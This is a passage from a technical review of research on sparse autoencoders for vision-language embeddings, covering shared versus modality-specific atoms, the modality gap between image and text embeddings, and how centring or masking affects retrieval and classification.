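The third measure, *functional and distributional agreement* (FDA), does not use the pairing between images and captions. Each atom has one amount of energy for images and another for texts. FDA finds the way to move energy between atoms that turns the image amounts into the text amounts with the smallest total distance, where each distance is 1 minus the cosine between the two atoms, multiplied by the energy moved. It then compares how much similarity bimodal and unimodal atoms contribute, relative to their energy. If bimodal atoms have half the energy and contribute 80 percent of the similarity, FDA is 4.

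The last measure is the loss of *recall* after removing all unimodal atoms. Recall is the share of inputs whose true partner ranks first among 256 candidates. In each cell, the value for the standard SAE comes first:

| Model | $R^2$ | Probing score | Alignment ratio | FDA | Recall lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.859 → 0.837 | 0.85 → 0.92 | 0.33 → 4.23 | 2.6 → 4.6 | 0.224 → 0.125 |
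| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.793 → 0.787 | 0.84 → 0.87 | 1.57 → 4.09 | 3.9 → 4.8 | 0.039 → 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.754 → 0.742 | 0.85 → 0.88 | 4.07 → 16.02 | 4.4 → 8.2 | 0.037 → 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.755 → 0.747 | 0.85 → 0.87 | 8.74 → 16.58 | 9.8 → 16.5 | 0.001 → 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 0.788 → 0.784 | 0.90 → 0.90 | 1.37 → 2.18 | 8.8 → 35.0 | 0.023 → 0.006 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.884 → 0.885 | 0.89 → 0.90 | 0.71 → 1.48 | 8.2 → 18.2 | 0.007 → −0.006 |

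The alignment ratio rises thirteenfold in the smaller CLIP model and by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9 in the other five models, although Dhimoïla and colleagues write that it rises by more than a factor of ten across models. FDA increases in all six models, by a factor of 1.2 to 4.

After alignment, pairs of unimodal atoms still supply about 6 percent of the total dot product in the OpenCLIP models, 20 percent in the two CLIP models, 31 percent in SigLIP and 40 percent in SigLIP2. These figures don't support the claim by Dhimoïla and colleagues, in the abstract of their ICLR 2026 paper, that bimodal atoms carry the "entire" alignment between modalities. The bimodal share is also counted generously, since it includes pairs in which only one of the two atoms is bimodal.

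The recall column supports their conclusion better. In SigLIP, removing the unimodal atoms lowers recall by only 0.006, although pairs of these atoms contribute almost a third of the dot product. Most of that third must therefore be similar for right and wrong captions, as expected if the atoms represent a nearly constant offset. In the smaller CLIP model, however, removing them still lowers recall by 0.125 after alignment, so some of its unimodal atoms do help to find the right caption.

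### How much does the penalty build in?

The alignment penalty rewards an SAE for using the same atoms on matching pairs, and the alignment ratio measures how much of the similarity between matching pairs involves shared atoms. A higher ratio is therefore close to what the SAE was trained to produce. FDA is less directly tied to the penalty, but it can match an atom with equal energy in both modalities to itself, without moving any energy, whether or not the atom means the same thing in both.

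The improvement also looks smaller when compared with other SAEs, because much of the thirteenfold rise comes from an unusually low starting point. For the smaller CLIP model, a plain TopK SAE without a penalty had an alignment ratio of 1.98, six times that of the standard matching pursuit SAE. It also had a higher FDA than the aligned SAE (8.8 against 4.6) and lost less recall (0.05 against 0.12), although its $R^2$ was lower, at 0.78. With 64 atoms per dimension and 50 active atoms, an ordinary BatchTopK SAE reached a ratio of 2.71, almost the same as the aligned SAE's 2.69.

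Dhimoïla and colleagues motivate their assumption partly by the fact that SAEs learn different atoms in different runs, but their penalty made the dictionaries for CLIP less reproducible. The average distance between dictionaries from different runs rose from 0.15 to 0.22 when they added the penalty, and from 0.26 to 0.32 in the larger setting.

Many unimodal atoms pointed towards the wrong modality without the penalty, but almost none did with it. This result is harder to dismiss as an artefact of the penalty, because the penalty doesn't reward it directly. An atom that fires only for images adds nothing to the cosine between an image's code and a caption's.

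In five of the six models, removing the unimodal atoms from SAEs trained *without* the penalty lowered recall by less than 0.04. In the smaller CLIP model, it lowered recall by 0.22 for the standard matching pursuit SAE, but by only 0.05 for TopK and BatchTopK. Matching images with text therefore depends mostly on bimodal atoms in ordinary SAEs too, at least with 20 active atoms per embedding. The penalty separates the two groups more cleanly, but shared atoms also form without it.

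For CLIP, an SAE that uses many unimodal atoms explains 86 percent of the variation in the embeddings ($R^2$), while one that relies more on shared atoms explains 84 percent. This difference is too small to show which set of atoms better reflects how the model organises its concepts. The result therefore weakens the evidence for a split into unimodal atoms, but doesn't establish that the model uses shared ones.

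A shared atom can also hide a difference in direction. If "surfboard" had an image direction and a text direction with a cosine of 0.6, an atom halfway between them would have a cosine of 0.89 with each. It would account for 80 percent of the squared length of both, and other atoms could supply the rest. Training on matching pairs encourages these in-between atoms, so the success of a shared dictionary doesn't rule out the objection that the same concept has different directions in images and texts.

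### Shared atoms in a generative model

These results all concern models that compress a whole image or text into one embedding. A generative model such as Qwen2.5-VL, which answers questions about pictures, instead passes image patches and pieces of text through the same network, and each has its own vector at every layer. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 256 active atoms on these vectors from the 7-billion-parameter version.

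For each atom, they collected the image regions and the words that activated it most. A vision-language model described the regions. A language model then summarised the images and the words separately and judged whether the two summaries agreed. Of the atoms with at least one clear summary, 66 to 77 percent had clear summaries for both images and text, depending on the layer. The two summaries agreed for only 29 to 33 percent of the atoms that had both. Multiplying the two rates shows that only about 20 to 25 percent of the atoms with at least one clear summary had a consistent meaning in images and text.

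Many atoms thus respond to both images and text without meaning the same thing in each. One atom, from a modified version of the SAE, responds to pictures of pugs and to the word "umpire". But another responds to dogs with their tongues out in both pictures and text.

These percentages depend heavily on the automatic judge. For an atom related to Big Ben, the image summary was "tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire" and the text summary was "Big Ben". A judge that missed the connection would count a shared concept as inconsistent. Liao and colleagues also don't report how often the judge rates summaries of unrelated atoms as consistent. The true share could therefore be higher or lower.

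Their modified SAE encourages each atom to cover one coherent region of an image. It raised the rate of agreement at all four layers they tested, for instance from 29 to 34 percent at layer 5, but it reduced the share of atoms that respond to both modalities, from 77 to 48 percent at layer 10. The overall share of atoms with a consistent meaning rose slightly at layer 5, from 23 to 24 percent, and fell at the other three layers, including from 22 to 14 percent at layer 15.

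## Does the same concept have the same direction in images and text?

An SAE can use one "surfboard" atom for photographs and captions even if their surfboard directions differ, because an atom halfway between the two directions can represent both. Measuring the angle between them requires learning image and text directions separately, as Lee and colleagues did in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper. They conclude that the directions differ, which they call *cross-modal feature heterogeneity*. They consider this a key cause of the modality split, where one concept activates different atoms for images and text.

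### The angle between matched atoms

In their model, a matching image and text share one sparse code $z$, but each concept has two directions, $\varphi_i$ for images and $\psi_i$ for text:

$$x=\sum_i z_i\,\varphi_i,\qquad y=\sum_i z_i\,\psi_i$$

If "baseball" has a weight of 0.5, it adds $0.5\,\varphi$ to the photograph's embedding and $0.5\,\psi$ to the caption's, where $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are the concept's directions in images and text. Using the same weight for both is a simplification, since captions leave out much of what a photograph shows.

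To estimate the directions, Lee and colleagues trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, each with 8,192 atoms, of which eight could fire for each input. They then compared every image atom with every text atom in two ways. The correlation between the two atoms' weights on matching image-text pairs indicates whether they represent the same concept. The *cosine distance*, which is 1 minus the cosine, measures how far apart they point. The correlation does not use the directions, so this method avoids the circularity of choosing atom pairs by their bridge score and then measuring their cosine.

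They applied it to base and large versions of CLIP, SigLIP2, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP, another CLIP-type model. In all of them, pairs of atoms with a higher correlation tended to be closer together, but even their distances did not concentrate near zero. One pair for "baseball" had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42.

A distance of 0.42 means a cosine of 0.58, or an angle of about 55 degrees. Random directions would have a cosine near zero, so the directions of the baseball atoms are much more similar than random ones, though not identical.

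The correlation of 0.67 leaves some doubt about whether the atoms represent the same concept. If both activate rarely, equally often and always with the same weight, about a third of the photographs that activate the image atom have captions that don't activate the text atom. The image atom might represent a player at bat, for example, and the text atom anything to do with the sport. Papadimitriou and colleagues' banana atoms differed in this way, with several narrow image atoms for one text atom. Atoms with different meanings should have different directions, whatever their modality.

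### Why accurate reconstruction favours two atoms

Suppose the image and text directions of a concept have a cosine of 0.5, such as (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866). An SAE with an atom for each direction can reconstruct both exactly. If it has only one atom for the concept, the best choice lies halfway between the two directions, at 30 degrees from each. Its cosine with each direction is 0.866, so it captures 0.866², or 75 percent, of the squared length. In each modality, a quarter of the concept's squared activation is lost. For a cosine of $\rho$, the loss is

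$$\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

or 21 percent for the baseball pair.

Lee and colleagues prove that a dictionary with a separate atom for every image direction and every text direction minimises reconstruction error when each input contains very few concepts and the dictionary has enough atoms for all the directions. The atoms would then split by modality even if nothing went wrong in training.

A smaller dictionary has to merge some directions, but not necessarily those for the same concept. Suppose the image direction for "surfboard" has a cosine of 0.58 with the text direction for "surfboard" and 0.70 with the image direction for "paddleboard". With equal weights, merging the two surfboard directions loses 0.42 of squared length in total, while merging the two image directions loses 0.30. The reconstruction error is therefore lower when one atom represents both surfboards and paddleboards in images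 than when one atom represents surfboards in both images and text.

Lee and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial embeddings with 1,024 shared concepts and 1,024 that occurred in only one modality. When the directions of a shared concept were close but not identical, a shared SAE often merged them and recovered them less accurately than two separate SAEs did. When the directions were identical, the shared SAE did better. Lee and colleagues describe these results as consistent with their theory, but the theory predicts that a shared SAE with enough atoms for every direction will keep even close directions apart, and this one had more than enough, at 8,192. The difference may arise because the theory describes the limit where each embedding contains very few concepts, while each artificial embedding contained about 15.

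### What the proofs leave out

The same analysis gives the minimum strength an alignment penalty needs for merging to lower the SAE's loss. For a cosine of 0.5, the Iso-Energy penalty, which rewards similar codes for matching pairs, would need a strength of at least 0.67. The group-sparse penalty, which penalises shared atoms less than separate ones, has a similar threshold that depends on the size of the weights. At about twice that threshold, the SAE minimises its loss by using no atoms at all.

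These thresholds don't carry over to real training. The calculation assumes a single concept, an encoder that uses the atoms themselves as its weights (*tied weights*) and no learned offset. For CLIP, Dhimoïla and colleagues typically set the strength of the Iso-Energy penalty to about 0.0001. The formula predicts that such a weak penalty would merge only directions with a cosine above 0.9999, yet the penalty changed their dictionaries considerably. The losses may be scaled differently, which could explain part of the discrepancy.

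The proofs also assume that each direction is reconstructed from a single atom, and this assumption matters more than the others. If two atoms can fire together, the rewriting from Kaushik and colleagues' theorem avoids the loss. The dictionary then consists of the image direction (1, 0) and the remainder (0, 1). The text direction is 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.866 × (0, 1), so the image and text share the atom (1, 0) and both reconstructions are exact.

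Even the weakest penalty would then favour sharing. The sum in the group-sparse penalty falls from 2 for separate atoms to 1.98 for the rewritten pair. The Iso-Energy penalty rewards the dot product of the two codes, which rises from 0 to 0.5. An SAE can therefore share atoms and still reconstruct accurately when the directions differ, but it needs an extra active atom to do so.

### Matching the atoms after training

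Lee and colleagues propose keeping the two SAEs separate and matching their atoms afterwards. The Hungarian algorithm pairs each image atom with one text atom to maximise the total correlation on the training pairs. The method then renumbers the text atoms to match, which changes neither their directions nor the reconstructions.

The test used the smaller CLIP model and SAEs trained on 2.8 million image-caption pairs from CC3M. Each input could use 32 atoms, and the two separate SAEs together had as many parameters as one shared SAE. The search for each photograph's caption compared sparse codes instead of embeddings. *Recall@1* is the percentage of searches in which the right answer comes first.

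| Method | Squared error, COCO | Image-to-text Recall@1 | Text-to-image Recall@1 | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 15.7 |
| Shared SAE, Iso-Energy penalty | 0.091 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 13.0 |
| Shared SAE, group-sparse loss | 0.105 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 26.6 |
| Separate SAEs, not matched | 0.089 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Separate SAEs, matched | 0.089 | 16.0 | 11.4 | 25.1 |

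Without matching, the codes are useless for retrieval because image atom 17, for example, is unrelated to text atom 17. Matching raises Recall@1 to more than twice that of the best alternative. For ImageNet classification, the group-sparse loss helps about as much as matching does.

This is good evidence that many image atoms have a text atom that fires for related content. We can infer little from it about the atoms' directions, because neither the matching nor the comparison of codes uses the angle between atoms. Matching could work equally well if the directions were identical or at right angles.

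The experiment also lacks an important control, which is to apply the same matching algorithm to a shared SAE. A shared SAE with a split dictionary has separate image and text atoms for many concepts, which the algorithm could match. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the improvement comes from training the SAEs separately or from the matching step alone.

The higher error of the group-sparse loss doesn't isolate the effect of merging directions either, because this loss also penalises large weights. That penalty can shrink the weights and make reconstruction worse even when no directions merge.

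Lee and colleagues repeated the test with other models and other numbers of active atoms. Each cell in the table below lists the results for the shared SAE, the group-sparse loss and the matched SAEs, in that order.

| Model and active atoms | Image-to-text Recall@1 | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 16 | 3.0 / 5.1 / 13.3 | 12.6 / 20.3 / 22.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 32 | 6.1 / 7.1 / 16.0 | 15.7 / 26.6 / 25.1 |
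| CLIP ViT-B/32, 64 | 9.8 / 11.8 / 11.2 | 15.0 / 33.0 / 19.3 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, 32 | 8.9 / 10.1 / 21.0 | 18.7 / 34.3 / 29.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 32 | 18.2 / 14.2 / 22.6 | 38.9 / 45.0 / 35.9 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, 32 | 26.5 / 23.7 / 27.4 | 50.9 / 53.9 / 42.4 |

The advantage of matching is largest with few active atoms and small models. With 64 active atoms, the group-sparse loss is slightly better than matching at finding captions, although Lee and colleagues claim that matching gives the strongest retrieval in every setting. In the larger OpenCLIP model, matching beats the shared SAE by only 0.9 points, which is less than the variation between runs. On ImageNet, the matched SAEs do worse than the shared SAE in both larger models.

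The shared SAE's recall more than triples as the number of active atoms rises from 16 to 64, as we would expect from the two-atom example. The larger models are harder to reconcile with the theory, because the shared SAE works much better there even though their matched atoms also point in different directions. Different directions therefore cannot be the only reason codes from a shared SAE match badly.

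One-to-one matching may also explain some of the weaker results. If one text atom corresponds to several image atoms, as with the bananas, the algorithm can pair it with only one.

### Would two SAEs for the same modality agree?

SAEs learn different dictionaries even when they are trained on the same data, so a distance of 0.42 between an image atom and a text atom is hard to interpret without the corresponding distance between atoms from two SAEs trained on the same modality. Lee and colleagues don't report this baseline.

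Research on language models suggests that an SAE's random start could have a large effect on the atoms it learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared SAEs trained on the same activations from Llama 3 8B with different random starts. Only 30 percent of the atoms had a close counterpart in the other dictionary. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) makes a similar comparison and counts atoms from two dictionaries as a pair if their cosine is above 0.7. The baseball atoms have a cosine of 0.58, so they would not count as a pair even if both SAEs had been trained on the same modality.

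SAEs trained from different random starts can agree much better than this. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that researchers should measure the consistency of SAEs, reports a score of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on a language model, where 1 means identical dictionaries. In Papadimitriou and colleagues' SAEs, only the most heavily used atoms agreed this well. A distance of 0.42 between two atoms could therefore plausibly come from random starts alone if the atoms are rare, but is unlikely to if they are common.

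The trend Lee and colleagues found doesn't resolve this, because an unstable or badly matched atom should have both a low correlation with its partner and a large distance from it. Lee and colleagues suggest that contrastive training aligns frequent concepts better than rare ones, which would also put the image and text directions of rare concepts further apart. But SAEs learn rare atoms less reliably, so the same pattern could appear even if the model's image and text directions were identical.

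Comparing image and text atoms one at a time may exaggerate their differences, because the two sets could span the same subspace even if their individual atoms differ. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that unstable atoms rarely reappear in a second run, but the subspace they span does. For example, one run might learn (1, 0) and (0, 1) while another learns (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Both pairs span the same plane, although no atom has a cosine above 0.8 with an atom from the other run.

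COCO is suitable for a baseline because each photograph has several captions. We could train one SAE on the first caption of every photograph and another on the second, match their atoms by correlation across the two captions, and measure the distances between matched atoms. This would repeat Lee and colleagues' procedure within one modality. Two captions of the same photograph often differ in content, as a photograph and its caption do, so this comparison is fairer than retraining on identical inputs. If text atoms with a correlation of 0.67 were also about 0.4 apart, the baseball pair would not be evidence of a difference between modalities.

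### One offset or a different change for each concept?

Even if image and text atoms are farther apart than this baseline, a single offset shared by all concepts could be the cause. Suppose the image and text atoms for "baseball" are each the sum of the same content component and a component along the modality gap, which points one way for images and the opposite way for text. If the gap component makes up 21 percent of each atom's squared length, the cosine between the atoms is 0.79 − 0.21 = 0.58, which matches the measured value.

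The atoms could easily absorb such a component, because the SAEs in Lee and colleagues' formulas do not subtract a mean before encoding. Only eight atoms are active at once, and a separate atom for the mean would take up one of them.

*Hide and Seek* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of black-box models, makes the working assumption that a concept adds the same vector in images and text. It describes the embedding of a dog, before scaling to length one, as the centre of the images or texts plus a shared vector for "dog". The paper takes the idea of two separate centres from Levi and Gilboa. Its method removes an estimate of the text centre before comparing a concept with images.

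Lee and colleagues prove, within their model, that a modality gap requires at least one concept to have different directions in images and text. They define a gap as an average cosine below 1 between matching pairs. A single "concept" that is active for every input, with one direction for images and another for text, would meet this requirement. That is a common offset between the two modalities, so the proof doesn't imply that "baseball" or any other subject has two directions.

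The change from text to image directions could also be more complex than one offset but simpler than a separate change for each concept. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) describe images with a vocabulary of text embeddings, as SpLiCE does, but first apply one learned *orthogonal map* to the whole vocabulary. Such a map is a rotation or reflection, so it changes the concepts' directions but keeps the angles between them. Their method, GRACE, learns the map by making reconstructed images easy to match with their originals and preserving the similarities between images. It doesn't require exact reconstruction, which they consider unrealistic because images and text have different geometries.

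A rotation by 60 degrees shows how this differs from an offset:

| Concept | Text direction | Image direction | Image minus text |
|---|---|---|---|
| surfboard | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.866) | (−0.5, 0.866) |
| dog | (0, 1) | (−0.866, 0.5) | (−0.866, −0.5) |

For both concepts, the cosine between the image direction and the text direction is 0.5. The differences in the last column are at right angles to each other, so no common offset could explain them, yet one rule describes both. If this pattern held generally, it would be misleading to say that each concept has its own discrepancy.

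GRACE does not establish that pattern. Peirone and colleagues report that GRACE matches human descriptions better than earlier methods, but it differs from them in several ways, including how it selects concepts. Its map may also do little more than turn the average text vector towards the average image vector. Each reconstruction is a weighted average of text embeddings, so it contains the part they all share.

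The last column suggests subtracting each text atom from its matched image atom and comparing the differences across concepts. If nearly all the differences point the same way, a common offset explains the distances. If they don't, one can fit a rotation to some of the concepts and check how well it predicts the others. Checking the other concepts is necessary because, in 512 dimensions, a rotation can map any set of 512 orthogonal directions exactly onto any other such set.

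Another test would use a model with almost no gap. *Cross the Gap* (2025), a study of how CLIP compares inputs within one modality, fine-tuned the smaller CLIP model at two temperatures. The distance between the image and text means was 0.88 at temperature 0.01 and 0.007 at temperature 1. If the distances between matched atoms also nearly vanished at temperature 1, the gap would be their likely cause. Fine-tuning changes more than the means, so the result would be easier to interpret alongside a simpler experiment that subtracts each modality's mean from the original embeddings before training the two SAEs.

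### Where the two positions differ

Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that shared atoms carry the information that connects images with text, while Lee and colleagues conclude that each modality needs its own directions. Their experiments on the smaller CLIP model differ in several ways that affect the results:

| | Dhimoïla and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | Matching pursuit, one dictionary | TopK, one dictionary for each modality |
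| Training data | 1 million pairs from LAION | 2.8 million pairs from CC3M |
| Total atoms (retrieval test) | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Active atoms | 20 | 8 for the angles, 32 for retrieval |
| Retrieval compares | Rebuilt embeddings | Sparse codes |

The last difference matters most. Suppose "baseball" has an image atom and a text atom with a cosine of 0.58, each with a weight of 0.5. When a program compares unmatched codes, the concept contributes nothing, because the two atoms have different indices. When it compares rebuilt embeddings, the concept contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.58, or about 0.15. When it compares matched codes, the concept contributes 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, whatever the angle between the atoms. A split dictionary can therefore work well in Dhimoïla and colleagues' retrieval test and fail in Lee and colleagues' without the two results conflicting about the model.

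Dhimoïla and colleagues' stronger evidence is that removing the atoms that activate for only one modality had little effect on retrieval in most models. This shows that the shared atoms preserve enough of each concept to match images with text. For the baseball pair, an atom halfway between the two directions would keep 79 percent of each direction's squared length, which could easily be enough. As they acknowledge, they analysed the embeddings rebuilt by the SAE, so their results cannot show what the original directions looked like.

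For their comparison, Lee and colleagues added the Iso-Energy penalty to a TopK SAE, but Dhimoïla and colleagues designed it for an SAE that uses matching pursuit. Recall@1 for finding captions fell from 6.1 to 4.7 with the penalty, but the penalised SAE's recall varied by 1.9 between runs, and its reconstruction error hardly changed. The penalty may have had almost no effect on the TopK SAE, so the result is not evidence that it fails with matching pursuit.

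According to Lee and colleagues, the assumption that a concept has the same direction in images and text is untested. However, Dhimoïla and colleagues had already tested their method on artificial embeddings in which the two directions differed. Neither group has shown whether the directions differ in CLIP.

Both sets of results are compatible with each concept having image and text directions that overlap substantially but are not identical. It is unclear whether the part that a shared atom misses, 21 percent in the baseball example, is a common offset or differs from concept to concept. If it is a common offset, one nearly constant atom for each modality could restore most of it. Dhimoïla and colleagues found text atoms of this kind. If it differs, two constant atoms would restore little of it, and many separate atoms would be needed.

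An experiment could compare these possibilities by training three SAEs on the same matching pairs, with the same number of active atoms. The first would have one direction for each concept and a separate offset for each modality. The second would add a single rotation between the image and text directions, and the third would let every concept have two unrelated directions. The third could use the design from *SAVERA*, which has a shared encoder and a separate decoder for each type of input, so one entry in the code can stand for different directions.

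The third SAE is the most flexible, so the comparison should use pairs that none of the SAEs saw during training. If the first reconstructed these pairs as well as the third, a common offset would be enough. If only the third did well, and it had no such advantage when trained on two captions of each photograph, that would be good evidence for cross-modal feature heterogeneity.

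## What happens when modality is removed or a concept is edited?

If a set of directions encodes only whether an input is an image or a text, removing those directions should not make search worse. If an atom stands for "blue", adding it to the embedding of a red stone should give something close to the embedding of a blue one. These interventions test the structure of the space more directly than counting which atoms are active. However, they change only the model's output embeddings, not how the model computes them.

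### Subtracting means or masking atoms

Dhimoïla and colleagues compared several ways of closing the modality gap in their six models. They applied all of them to embeddings rebuilt by an SAE. With $\hat{x}$ for a rebuilt image embedding, and $\mu_I$ and $\mu_T$ for the mean image and text embeddings, three of the methods are

$$\text{centring: }\hat{x}-\mu_I\qquad\text{shifting: }\hat{x}-\mu_I+\frac{\mu_I+\mu_T}{2}\qquad\text{masking: }\sum_k\delta_k z_k d_k$$

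Centring and shifting both adjust the image and text embeddings using each modality's own mean. Centring moves both means to the origin, and shifting moves them to the point halfway between their original positions. Masking rebuilds each embedding from only the bimodal atoms, because $\delta_k$ is 1 for bimodal atoms and 0 for unimodal atoms.

The table gives averages over the six models. Each recall search again has 256 candidates, and the changes are relative to the full rebuilt embeddings.

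| | Distance between means, LAION | Distance between means, COCO | Recall, LAION | Recall, COCO | Zero-shot accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt embeddings | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.820 | 0.611 | 0.440 |
| Centring | 0.01 | 0.43 | +0.010 | +0.004 | +0.020 |
| Shifting | 0.01 | 0.43 | −0.084 | −0.111 | −0.025 |
| Masking | 0.05 | 0.16 | −0.026 | −0.052 | +0.007 |

On LAION, the smaller CLIP model, CLIP ViT-B/32, accounts for about three quarters of the total drop in recall from masking. Its recall falls by 0.12, while recall in each of the other five models falls by at most 0.02. On COCO, recall falls by between 0.03 and 0.10 in every model, so the claim that masking does no harm holds better on LAION, the kind of data on which Dhimoïla and colleagues trained the SAEs.

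Centring and shifting differ only by a constant vector, yet one slightly improves recall and the other clearly lowers it. Let $x'$ and $y'$ be the centred embeddings of an image and a text, and $m$ the vector that shifting adds to both. Their dot product is

$$(x'+m)\cdot(y'+m)=x'\cdot y'+x'\cdot m+m\cdot y'+m\cdot m$$

When an image is the query, the second and fourth terms are the same for every caption. The third term, $m\cdot y'$, differs between captions but does not depend on the image, so it favours the same captions in every search. Adding a random vector instead of $m$ to both modalities also lowered recall, by 0.062 on LAION. The original embeddings contain a similar term, the average image's dot product with each caption. Centring removes that term, which may be why it improved recall on LAION in five of the six models.

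Centring has the best recall but leaves the image and text distributions separate. In the distance test described earlier, CLIP embeddings scored 0.99 after centring and 0.63 after masking. Sharma and Saxena also found that images and texts remained separable after centring in 21 of their 23 combinations of model and dataset.

The *Wasserstein distance*, which is how far one would have to move the points of one set, on average, to turn it into the other, shows a similar pattern. For the smaller CLIP model on LAION, it was 0.68 for the rebuilt embeddings, 0.69 after centring and 0.36 after masking. Two random samples of images would also have a distance above zero, and without that figure it is hard to tell how close 0.36 is to a complete merger. An accuracy of 0.63 in the distance test suggests that some difference remains.

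Masking transfers better to new data than centring. Dhimoïla and colleagues used the LAION means throughout, and subtracting them from COCO embeddings leaves about half of the gap. Masking removes what the unimodal atoms contribute to each input, so the amount removed can change with the data. However, a user with a sample of COCO embeddings could compute new means, and centring would then bring the distance between the image and text means to zero on COCO as well.

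### How much the rebuilding itself costs

All these changes in recall start from embeddings that have already lost information. The table shows recall for the original embeddings, the rebuilt ones and the masked ones:

| | LAION: original → rebuilt → masked | COCO: original → rebuilt → masked |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.97 → 0.88 → 0.76 | 0.71 → 0.53 → 0.43 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.97 → 0.91 → 0.89 | 0.74 → 0.57 → 0.54 |
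| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.98 → 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.68 → 0.63 |
| SigLIP | 0.96 → 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.81 → 0.64 → 0.58 |

In every model tested on COCO, replacing embeddings with their SAE reconstructions harms image-caption matching more than masking does. The part of the embedding that the SAE fails to reconstruct, which belongs to neither the bimodal nor the unimodal atoms, therefore helps to match images with captions. Bimodal atoms carry most of the alignment that survives in the reconstruction, but the claim that they carry all of the original alignment is too strong.

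One could avoid the loss by subtracting only the unimodal atoms' contribution from the original embedding. This would keep the part of the embedding that the atoms don't explain, including any modality information in it, so the gap might not close as fully. But if recall stayed at its original level and the distance test fell to about 0.5, the unimodal atoms would account for modality in the model's actual embeddings.

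### Why the same change helps one task and harms another

Sharma and Saxena tested four changes to the original CLIP and SigLIP embeddings on three tasks. Three of the changes act on the direction of greatest variation, which nearly coincides with the mean difference. The first subtracts each modality's average position along this direction, the second deletes the direction, and the third deletes it and rescales the vectors to length one. The fourth centres the embeddings and then rescales them in the same way.

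| Change | Classification accuracy, in points | Search in the other modality, mean recall | Search in a mixed collection, NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average position | −2.06 | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Delete the direction | −2.13 | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Delete it and rescale | −9.14 | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Centre and rescale | +2.47 | −0.014 | +0.169 |

NDCG@10 is highest when the right item is ranked first, and 0 when it is not among the first ten results. Every change improves search in a mixed collection and harms search in the other modality, while classification can improve or worsen. The distance left between the means does not predict the outcome. Two of the changes, subtracting the average position and centring, nearly close the gap but have opposite effects on classification.

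Subtracting the images' average coordinate along the gap can change a classifier's answer because the class sentences have slightly different positions along it. Suppose the images' average coordinate is 0.40, the sentence for "dog" is at −0.42 and the sentence for "frog" is at −0.38. Subtracting 0.40 from an image's coordinate raises its score with "dog" by 0.168 and with "frog" by 0.152. An image that scored 0.250 with "dog" and 0.260 with "frog" now scores 0.418 and 0.412, so the classifier's answer changes from "frog" to "dog".

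In Sharma and Saxena's experiments, this subtraction changed 27 percent of all answers. About 8 percent of all answers went from right to wrong, about 6 percent went from wrong to right, and the other changes were from one wrong answer to another. The small loss in accuracy therefore understates how much the answers changed.

Centring both the images and the class sentences does something more useful. With $t_c$ for the embedding of the sentence for class $c$, and before rescaling,

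$$(x-\mu_I)\cdot(t_c-\mu_T)=x\cdot t_c-\mu_I\cdot t_c+\text{terms that are the same for every class}$$

Centring subtracts from each class the score that an average image would give it. If the sentence for "frog" lies close to images of every kind, centring removes that advantage. The other changes remove only the part of this score that comes from one direction, which can leave the classes less evenly matched than before.

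The modality gap affects search in a mixed collection most directly. Sharma and Saxena put images and texts into one index and counted only the query's partner in the other modality as correct. Two inputs of the same modality usually have a higher cosine similarity than a picture and its caption, so items of the query's modality filled the top of the results when the embeddings were unchanged. The average NDCG@10 over 48 settings was 0.0002. Deleting the main direction raised it to 0.216, and centring raised it to 0.242. Deleting the direction with the second-largest variation gave 0.001.

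That near-zero baseline comes from a severe test where every correct answer is in the disadvantaged modality. On MixBench, where the query is a text and a document can contain an image, a text or both, unchanged embeddings already scored 0.454. Deleting the direction raised this score to 0.661, while centring raised it to 0.689.

Sharma and Saxena tested their account on an OpenCLIP model they had not used to develop it. They predicted from geometry alone whether each change would help or harm each task, and got 10 of 12 right. Their predictions of the size of the effects were much less accurate, and only one of seven measured effects fell within its predicted interval.

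### Grouping pictures and texts by subject

Sorting a mixed collection into groups is more sensitive to the gap than finding a caption. In the surfboard example, the two photographs have 0.8 as their third coordinate and the two captions have −0.8. The photograph of the surfboard, (0.6, 0, 0.8), is 1.6 away from its caption, (0.6, 0, −0.8), but only 0.85 from the photograph of the dog, (0, 0.6, 0.8). An algorithm that looks for two compact groups will therefore separate photographs from captions. A search for the surfboard photograph's caption gives the right answer with or without centring, but centring changes the groups to "surfboard" and "dog" because each photograph then coincides with its caption.

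Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, make this argument in general form. If images and texts about one subject lie on opposite sides of their common centre, at a distance of half the gap, the gap adds a quarter of its squared length to the average squared distance from that centre. (Their equation moves both modalities in the same direction, which would leave the distances unchanged, but the argument works with opposite shifts.)

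Their most direct evidence comes from MSR-VTT, a set of captioned video clips labelled by category. They shifted a trained model's embeddings to vary the gap, then grouped them with a standard clustering algorithm. They scored the groups with *V-Measure*, which is 100 when the groups match the labelled categories exactly. Closing the gap raised the score by 17.5 points and hardly affected the search for matching items.

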